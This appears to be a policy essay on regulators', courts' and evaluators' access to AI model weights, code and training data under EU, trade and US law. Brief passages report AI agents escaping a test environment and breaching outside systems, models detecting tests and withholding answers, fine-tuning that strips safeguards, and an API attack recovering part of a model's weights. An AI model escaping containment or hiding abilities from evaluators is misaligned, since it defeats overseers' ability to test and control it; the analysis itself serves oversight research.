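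The ruling concerns a person's rights over their own data, so it gives nobody a right to inspect a model. It could even help developers, because if a formula is a poor explanation of a credit score, a trillion weights would be a worse one, and a claimant would have trouble justifying a request for them. But a company can no longer settle a dispute simply by asserting secrecy. It has to show the secret to someone who can check the claim. Nobody checks redactions this way under California's SB 53.

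### Whether Article 78 favours companies

Critics think that the Act's confidentiality rules favour companies. A person harmed by an AI system, or a researcher who studies such systems, generally cannot read the documents that regulators collect. Outsiders therefore have to trust an authority that may be short of staff or reluctant to confront a large employer. Because officials may request only "strictly necessary" data, companies can also contest each request. A company risks little by exaggerating and calling most of its documentation secret, because in ordinary supervision nobody outside the authority will ask to see it.

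Others consider the system workable because intermediaries can examine secrets on the public's behalf. For example, under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documentation about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test. A national authority that cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside a product can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The company that sells the product does not have to see the model developer's secrets, just as a drug maker does not have to see its supplier's master file.

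The supporters are more persuasive about weights and training code, because publishing them would destroy their value and tell a rejected job applicant nothing useful. The critics are more persuasive about test results and risk assessments, which the public could use and which Article 78 protects just as strongly if a company can describe them as confidential business information. In either case, the system depends on regulators who are able and willing to examine the material.

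### How the Commission has used its powers

Until its powers to demand access began in August 2026, the Commission could only ask companies for it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. The British AI Security Institute had tested Mythos by then, but EU officials had not. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the new powers began.

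The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29 and describes two groups. The first covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. The EU's requirement to publish a summary resembles California's.

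Security incidents soon became the Commission's main concern. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. She said that officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, written questions have limited value, which strengthens the case for direct access.

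In early December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission might open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It has not announced any demand for source code or weights.

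The Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts consider the Act inapplicable for that reason, while a Commission official has argued that it can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. The experts' interpretation would usually prevent the Commission from demanding access to the weights of unreleased models, which are often a developer's most valuable.

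The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has not explained whether it would connect to models that stay with their developers or bring the weights into these environments. If it brought them in, one set of government computers could eventually hold the weights of several competing developers. Those weights would be a more attractive target than the vaccine files that hackers accessed at the EMA.

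### Source-code clauses

Trade agreements restrict some of these demands. In 2014, Chinese rules required banks' technology suppliers to file source code with the regulator. American companies feared that the code would reach Chinese competitors, and China suspended the rules the next year. The United States and its partners began to include clauses in their trade agreements that stop a government from demanding source code as a condition of entering its market.

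Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries that Britain later joined, prohibits governments from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used in critical infrastructure. It has no express exception for regulators' investigations, so a government that needed one would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect health.

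Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, is broader because it has no mass-market limit and also protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code". However, it lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Under a footnote, such disclosure does not harm the code's status as a trade secret.

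The USMCA therefore allows most targeted demands for source code but makes routine filing requirements risky. If Canada suspected an American AI product of breaking its law, it could demand the product's source code. But if Canada required every foreign developer to file its code before launch, the rule would look like a condition of sale, and Canada would struggle to justify it as a specific investigation. The CFTC's first plan for trading algorithms would have been easier to defend, because firms would have kept their own code and produced it on request.

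Article 207 of the EU's trade agreement with Britain prohibits either side from requiring access to source code owned by the other side's companies, whether or not the demand is a condition of sale. It makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect the safety of users online, and its general exceptions cover certification procedures. If the Commission demanded code from a developer in London, the developer could complain that the demand broke the agreement, and the Commission would cite the safety exception. It is open to dispute whether that exception covers a risk such as weapons development, which threatens many people who never use the product.

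None of these clauses protects OpenAI or Anthropic from the AI Act, because the United States has no agreement with the EU that contains one. Companies also cannot enforce the clauses themselves. They have to persuade their government to bring a dispute, and it may have reasons not to.

Critics argue that source-code clauses protect software companies from scrutiny as well as from theft. In a 2022 paper, *Algorithms Off-limits?*, the legal scholar Kristina Irion warned that the clauses would make it harder to hold software makers accountable. Exceptions such as the USMCA's partly address this objection by letting officials and courts demand code, but they would give less protection to a law that required developers to open their code to independent researchers.

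### The American change of position

For years the United States was the leading advocate of these clauses. In October 2023, during negotiations on digital trade at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Biden administration withdrew its support for proposed rules on source code and the free flow of data. It wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who favours stricter regulation of those companies, welcomed the decision, but Senator Ron Wyden, also a Democrat, called it a gift to China. The text that many WTO members agreed on in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

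The withdrawal did not affect the USMCA, so the United States remained bound by a rule that it no longer wanted to extend. The Trump administration then returned to the older policy, but applied it only to the other country. Under a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia may not require American companies to transfer source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. The United States did not accept the same obligation, so it can still require disclosure from Malaysian companies.

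### Whether weights count as source code

Treaty interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the words. Weights are not source code in that sense, because programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and nobody can read weights as instructions. The Commission's rules support this reading by listing the two separately, though those rules have no authority over the meaning of a trade agreement.

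The USMCA's reference to algorithms gives developers a better argument. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A model answers a question by multiplying and adding numbers in a fixed order, and without the weights the code describes a network that can do nothing useful. A developer could therefore argue that the algorithm that solves the problem requires both the code and the weights, and that the clause would fail in its purpose if a government could demand the weights.

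The words "expressed in that source code" make it hard to extend the protection to weights. The steps appear in the code, but the weights are the numbers those steps use, and they sit in a separate file. An arbitration panel would have to stretch the text to cover them, and a government could reply that negotiators have used broader wording when they wanted to protect all proprietary technology. The USMCA's investment chapter, for example, forbids governments to make investors transfer "a particular technology, a production process, or other proprietary knowledge" to someone in their territory. That phrase would easily cover weights, as would the similar wording in the Malaysian agreement, but the investment rule helps only companies that invest in the country concerned.

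The CPTPP and the EU–UK agreement do not mention algorithms, so the argument that they protect weights is weaker. Training code is source code under all three agreements, although a government could argue that the clauses protect only the code of the product on sale, not the programs used to make it.

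## US federal bills and orders that reach model weights

No federal law requires AI developers to hand over model weights. A Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand them, while an executive order invites developers to give officials early access to their strongest models. A House bill would instead rely on private inspectors, and officials could check their findings. The Defense Production Act, an older law, may already let a president demand some of the same material.

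### The Senate bill: weights on request

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) contains the most direct demand for model weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply whatever the programme needs, such as a system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its training. These are only examples, so the department could also ask for training code.

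A developer that refused could not release its system or give outsiders access to it, and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The duty covers anyone who has taken steps to start a large enough training run, so the department could demand the weights of a model that its developer never planned to sell.

The bill has no clause on trade secrets, confidentiality or the Freedom of Information Act. It sets no security standard for stored weights and does not require the department to delete them afterwards or to try less intrusive methods first. The testing would be "classified", which should keep the results from the public, but the bill does not classify the weights.

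General law would provide some of the missing protection. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act would let the department refuse requests for the weights, and the Trade Secrets Act would make it a crime for department employees to leak them. However, the bill calls for outside assessors to help with the testing, and their confidentiality duties would depend largely on the contracts the department wrote.

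The case for the bill is that Congress should base AI regulation on the government's own test results. Officials who hold the weights can fine-tune a model to see whether its safeguards can be removed, and can run "blind" evaluations that the developer can't prepare for. The Department of Energy is also a sensible choice, because its laboratories already guard nuclear weapons designs.

These are good reasons to give officials close access to the weights, but weaker reasons to let them take a copy, because the European Commission's rules allow officials to do similar tests on the developer's own computers. A department that collected every leading developer's weights would create a single target for theft, as trading firms feared when the CFTC asked for their source code. The programme would also have to draw up options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization",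 which would be unlikely to encourage companies to trust it with their main asset. The bill offers no compensation, so a developer that objected would have to rely on the Takings Clause.

### Executive Order 14409: access by agreement

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

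The order does not define "access", so either a connection that the developer monitors or a copy of the weights on a government computer would qualify. Access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements", which is far more protection than the Senate bill offers. But the order gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government, so a developer's protection depends on the agreement it signs and on general law.

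Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (Blaze Media, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the models would be hosted in secure environments during the review and that the framework exempts open-source models. Even if this is right, it does not establish whether the government or the developer would run those environments, the detail that matters most for weights.

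Supporters mostly praised the order for its restraint. Trump had called off signing an earlier version, which had a 90-day review, because he thought it might slow innovation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could complete the review without delaying a release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Sacks expected the framework to cover only models with a big jump in hacking ability.

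Fewer commentators have defended the secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* concedes that nobody approves medicines by a secret method, but argues that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. Hickok (2026) objects in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an intelligence agency would judge the models and help choose who gets them early, with no duty to give Congress an unclassified summary.

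De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that AI reviews could work like export reviews, for which the government has long published the technical thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its test methods classified. That seems right, because a published threshold would reveal no developer's secrets.

Confidentiality protects a company that has submitted a model, but it also makes it hard for other developers to know what they would have to hand over and on what terms. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right asked in September for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing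 AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to say that it had submitted its Astra model. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders could not find out about it.

### Whether developers can refuse

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration reportedly approved a broad release in July.

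*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute had already warned that officials could use early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

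These events are good evidence that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. No official has publicly demanded weights, and nothing in these events suggests that the government has forced anyone to give them up. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorizes. A developer that gives in to informal pressure would benefit less from this, since it may have no formal decision to challenge.

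### The Defense Production Act

De Mooy thinks the government could force companies to hand over models only by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Presidents have used or threatened to use two parts of it against AI developers.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under it requiring companies to report on their training of powerful models, the results of their safety tests, and their weights. Companies had to report who held the weights and how they were protected, but did not have to hand over the files. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, wrote in January 2024 that the reporting was about to start. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring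 quarterly reports. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The revocation did not change the Act. Title VII also authorises inspection of a company's records and property, so a future president could try to use it to examine weights. Unlike the Senate bill, Title VII has its own secrecy rule. If the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what they obtain unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

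Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act if Anthropic did not drop its contractual bans on using Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thought Hegseth probably meant Title I and called that "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting duty. Rozenshtein distinguished a demand for Claude without the contract terms from a demand that Anthropic retrain it without its safeguards. In the Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt, said either would be unprecedented.

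Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reported. The Pentagon separately labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that label in court. The government has not announced a Title I order against any AI developer.

Regulations under Title I of the Defense Production Act generally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, which could include a copy of a model's weights. Anthropic, for example, sells the use of Claude but not its weights. However, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order anyway, and no court has decided how far that power goes for software. Trump invoked part of the Act for oil production as recently as October 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production,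 refining*.

### The FRONTIER Act: auditors and licensed verifiers

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would pay more attention to the developers' secrets. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. It uses the same computing threshold as the Senate bill, but its duties grow with the size of the company:

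| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside inspection | A yearly audit of whether it follows its published plan for managing catastrophic risks | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier that judges whether the plan and safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months |

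The bill would give auditors and verifiers access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. It does not specify whether this includes weights, but a verifier whose tests involved fine-tuning could make a good case for working with them.

Under Section 4, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". Under Section 5, the developer's security rules for a licensed verifier must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier must describe in its report any material limit on its access. A ban on taking notes might therefore be lawful for an auditor but too broad for a verifier.

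The verifier must also keep an unredacted copy of each report and its supporting materials for at least five years, so a verifier with several clients could accumulate the secrets of competing developers. Test results would normally be enough to support a report, so verifiers should not need to keep weights, but the bill does not rule it out. The bill leaves much of the detail on protecting trade secrets to future regulations. It gives verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, but that immunity does not appear to cover an ordinary leak of a client's secrets.

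The Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security and the Attorney General could see the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials on request. Material disclosed to the Under Secretary under section 5 would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). That exemption does not mention material given to the Attorney General, or the unredacted documents that developers must send the Under Secretary under section 4. For both, developers would have to rely on FOIA's Exemption 4.

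### Who checks the redactions

Developers could redact the documents they publish under section 4 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their methods of preventing risks. They would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full version. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the developer keeps the full version.

Section 5 has a stricter rule for verifiers' reports, from which developers may redact only what is "reasonably necessary". The Under Secretary must review a redaction within 30 days if the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considers it too broad. A developer that published an improperly redacted report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. This procedure is close to the one Hattingh proposed for state laws, but it does not apply to section 4 documents, and members of the public could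 not ask for a review.

The bill's provisions on sharing reports with states are less carefully drafted. One sends participating state attorneys general a redacted copy of each verifier's report, but another lets them opt in to receive the reports submitted to the Under Secretary, which are unredacted. If they received the unredacted reports, their states' records laws could determine what the public sees.

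### Support and opposition

Obernolte argues that the bill would give developers clear rules and focus oversight on the largest companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. But it wants officials to be able to make a company fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

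A more basic concern is that the developer would choose its own verifier, which would have a commercial reason to keep the developer happy. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe, but the harm might already have happened. The Senate bill avoids this conflict of interest by having the government run the tests, but the government would then have the weights.

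Preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law, has drawn the most opposition. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring developers to provide weights, training data or source code for audits of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this clause targets laws like SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The larger draft behind the bill would also have overridden AB 2013.

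Another clause would limit the president. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to time limits and court review. No other official could restrict a model on that ground by any other means. An export order like the one against Anthropic would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk, though an administration could try to justify it on other grounds.

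### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill the current Congress has not passed by the time the new one meets in January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 would have to be reintroduced.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law, so a state could probably require access to weights for a safety audit, which the July text would have prohibited. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

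Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless Congress overrides a veto, Trump can keep Executive Order 14409 and its framework in place.

Committees can act sooner, because the majority controls their subpoenas. Several Democrats have promised to investigate technology companies, and one committee could try to obtain the secret framework while another demanded a developer's internal safety records. Companies would have less protection in Congress than at an agency. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, but the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause shields members from lawsuits over anything they reveal in a hearing or on the floor, including trade secrets.

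## Examining code and models without handing over a copy

Inspection access keeps the files under the owner's control, which avoids most of the risks of having an agency or a congressional committee hold a copy. American courts have long handled source code this way in lawsuits between competitors. AI developers now do something similar with outside safety evaluators, though the limits that protect a developer's secrets can also keep evaluators from seeing a danger.

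### The source-code room

Companies that sue each other over patents or stolen trade secrets may need to read each other's software to prove their case. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such lawsuits, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. It lets the parties use an opponent's secrets only for the lawsuit, and it treats source code as follows:

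- The owner loads the code onto a computer with no network connection, in a secured room.
- The opponent's outside lawyers and approved experts may read it. The owner learns each expert's name and employment history beforehand and can object.
- Readers can search the code on screen but cannot copy it to a device. They may ask for printouts of limited passages for court filings or expert reports.
- The owner may watch the readers, but only to make sure that they copy nothing.

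Because readers may still remember an idea, the model order also bans them from working on related patent applications until two years after the case ends.

Judges adjust the details when the parties disagree. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 case in which the court made EPL's reviewers take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied and banned phones from the room. EPL also had to justify any printout request that Apple contested. Some orders protect more than code. The definition in Justia's *ITRenew, Inc. v. Blancco Technology Group et al* includes comments, revision histories, and formulas that describe a program's algorithms in detail, which would cover most of what a developer keeps with its training code.

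Experts can find serious faults under these conditions. In *In re: Toyota Motor Corp.* (2011), Judge James Selna approved a source-code order for lawsuits claiming that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves. NASA engineers had found no electronic cause. Michael Barr, a software expert, later studied the engine-control code under tight security and told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that a fault in it could hold the throttle open. The jury found Toyota liable.

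### Training data and chat logs

Training datasets are too large to read in full, so lawyers in the copyright cases against AI developers had to adapt the source-code room. In September 2024, the authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company on an inspection protocol, which a magistrate judge adopted, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The authors' representatives would inspect the data at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection, and could take notes but not copy any of the data. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let outsiders see its training data.

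In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company and the authors suing it agreed on more detailed terms in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order* (2025). The review computer would come with Python and standard packages for analysing data and text, and the authors could ask for other software. They could also run scripts to collect relevant passages automatically. When they requested excerpts to take away, Anthropic had five business days to supply them or object, and a judge would settle any remaining dispute. Reviewers had to give their names three days ahead, show photo identification and sign a log each day. To keep the authors' notes secret, Anthropic's lawyers could not read them and its staff could watch only from outside the room.

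Experts who inspect code on the owner's machines can lose their work. In November 2024 *The New York Times*, which is also suing OpenAI, told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results that its experts had stored on one of the inspection machines. The newspaper said it had no reason to think this was deliberate, but its experts had to repeat much of the work.

Some judges have required more than inspection. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to produce all of "English Colang", a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had offered only documents of at least 20,000 words and argued that producing the rest would expose the data on a less secure system. The authors suing OpenAI replied that the longer documents would not reveal every infringement. The judge agreed with them, but let OpenAI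 keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record and told the parties to file a security protocol under seal. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge allowed discovery of the data Meta had used for fine-tuning, but did not require the raw versions because of their size.

In the largest order, in November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to give the *Times* and other news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 percent of them had nothing to do with the claims. It wanted to search the conversations itself and produce only the relevant ones. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats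 Become Evidence* (2026), three safeguards persuaded the court: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order already applied. The dispute was mainly about users' privacy, but it also shows that a judge might refuse to let the owner do the search instead of its opponent.

Experts have examined model weights under protective orders, but none of the widely reported orders in these cases made a developer hand over a copy. The plaintiffs have had little reason to seek one, because training data shows what a developer copied and prompting the model shows whether it repeats protected text. In a lawsuit over stolen weights, however, experts would have to compare the two companies' files. They could do that in a secure room with a program that reports only how closely the weights match.

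### State v. Pickett

Criminal defendants have found it harder to get access to code. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, criticised courts for denying them the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. In 2015 a California appeals court protected the code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person.

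A New Jersey appeals court ruled the other way on the same program in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with a fatal shooting in Jersey City and relied on TrueAllele's analysis of DNA from a handgun and a ski mask. Cybergenetics, which makes the program, offered to let Pickett's expert read the code, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would owe $1 million if the company's secrets leaked. The program had about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, the company's own estimate, reading them would have taken the expert about eight and a half years of full-time work.

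The prosecutors argued that published studies had already validated TrueAllele. The court replied that studies cannot show that the code carries out the method correctly. It noted that experts who read the code of other forensic programs had found errors that validation studies had missed. One reviewer found that New York City's DNA program sometimes dropped data from its calculations with no warning to the user.

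The judges ordered the company to give the defence access under a protective order. They told trial courts to consider whether the defendant has a rational basis for the request (including expert support), how specific the request is, and whether a protective order or similar safeguard can protect the company. Other facts of the case can also matter.

*Pickett* binds only New Jersey's trial courts, but its reasoning about conditions applies more widely. Access means little if its terms prevent an expert from doing the work. Reviewing 170,000 lines of code is also faster now because AI tools can read them in minutes, but only if the protective order lets the expert install such a tool on the offline computer.

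### Asking a model questions

To learn how a finished AI model behaves, an evaluator has to run it, usually by sending it questions through an API, as paying customers do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models this way since GPT-4.

Questioning a model can establish that it has a dangerous ability, for example if it gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent. Failure is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have asked badly, the model's safeguards may have blocked the answer, or the model may have detected the test and withheld the answer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore list a version without safeguards among the things evaluators need. They also want each version to have its own identifier,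 since a developer could otherwise submit one version for testing and sell another.

Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that a developer could use for training or that would help someone build a weapon. When OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the organisers used a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their most secret set. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem as an overlap between the information the model's owner wants to keep private and the information the evaluator requires. If the evaluator's private information also overlaps with what the owner requires, the problem is mutual, and an ordinary API protects only the owner's information.

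Even the owner's protection is incomplete, because a model's answers reveal something about it. Evaluators like to see the probability that a model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30 percent of the time. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read that figure directly, while one who sees only answers must ask the question about 230 times to estimate it with a standard error of three percentage points.

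The same numbers can expose the model's design. To choose a word, a language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every word in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the matrix's *h* columns, and *h* may be only a few thousand when the vocabulary contains 100,000 words. Someone who collects more than *h* complete lists can stack them in a table and compute its rank, the number of independent rows, which equals *h*. If *h* is 4,096, about 5,000 questions would be enough. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on two small OpenAI models, and for less than $20 they found *h* and recovered the final matrix in an equivalent form. OpenAI and Google then restricted what their APIs return.

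That attack recovers only a small piece of the weights. Distillation recovers none, but it can reproduce much of what the model does. In 2023 Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples for less than $500 and used them to train Alpaca, a small model that imitated it. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such imitations copied the original's style much better than its knowledge. Larger efforts may do better, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

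An evaluator who asks 50,000 questions under a contract is a minor risk by comparison. The risk grows if the evaluator also sees the model's private reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers partly because it is such good training material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it to the nonprofit evaluator METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The 20 million conversations that OpenAI had to produce in court are also a large sample of its models' answers, so the protective order in that case guards against imitation as well as invasions of privacy.

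### Changing a model without holding it

With fine-tuning access, an evaluator sends training examples to the developer, which uses them to adjust a copy of the model on its own computers. The evaluator then tests the altered copy with prompts but never receives its weights.

Fine-tuning a model is the most direct way to learn how well its safeguards would survive if somebody stole it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service, for less than 20 cents, could undo its safeguards. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model conceals in ordinary tests.

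Fine-tuning still shows only how a model behaves. If the model remains harmless afterwards, a better set of examples might have produced a different result. Developers also screen the examples that customers upload, so an evaluator needs an exemption for a realistic test, and the developer then learns exactly what the evaluator tried. The altered model is also hazardous, and its answers can help an imitator more than the original's because it no longer refuses.

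### Inspecting weights on site

An evaluator at the developer's office can run the model and examine its internal calculations. Researchers can record which internal features become active as a model answers, or suppress one and see how the answer changes. They may detect that a model is treating a question as a test, even if its answers never show it.

In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but weaker evidence for access to weights in particular, because the successful teams also searched the training data.

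Nobody can yet certify that a model is safe by inspecting its weights. Researchers can interpret only part of what happens inside a large model, so an inspection that finds no fault does not rule out a hidden one.

On-site work prevents evaluators from leaving with the weights, but they can easily memorise the model's architecture. A weight file normally labels each block of numbers and gives its dimensions, so anyone who opens it can see how many layers the model has and how large they are. A developer that wants to hide the architecture has to keep evaluators away from the raw file and give them tools that carry out approved operations, which the evaluators must then trust.

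### Secure hardware

Some chips can create a secure enclave, a protected area that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the computer's operator cannot read what is inside. Two parties who distrust each other could use one for a test:

1. They agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and releases only a score.
2. The chip signs a statement that identifies the program it is running, and each side checks the statement.
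3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs, releases the score and erases everything else.

The enclave keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator. The result also leaks very little, because a score out of 500 has 501 possible values and so carries at most about 9 bits of information, compared with 16 trillion bits for the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The enclave can add a digital fingerprint of the weight file to the result, which would let the developer prove later that it released the model the evaluator tested.

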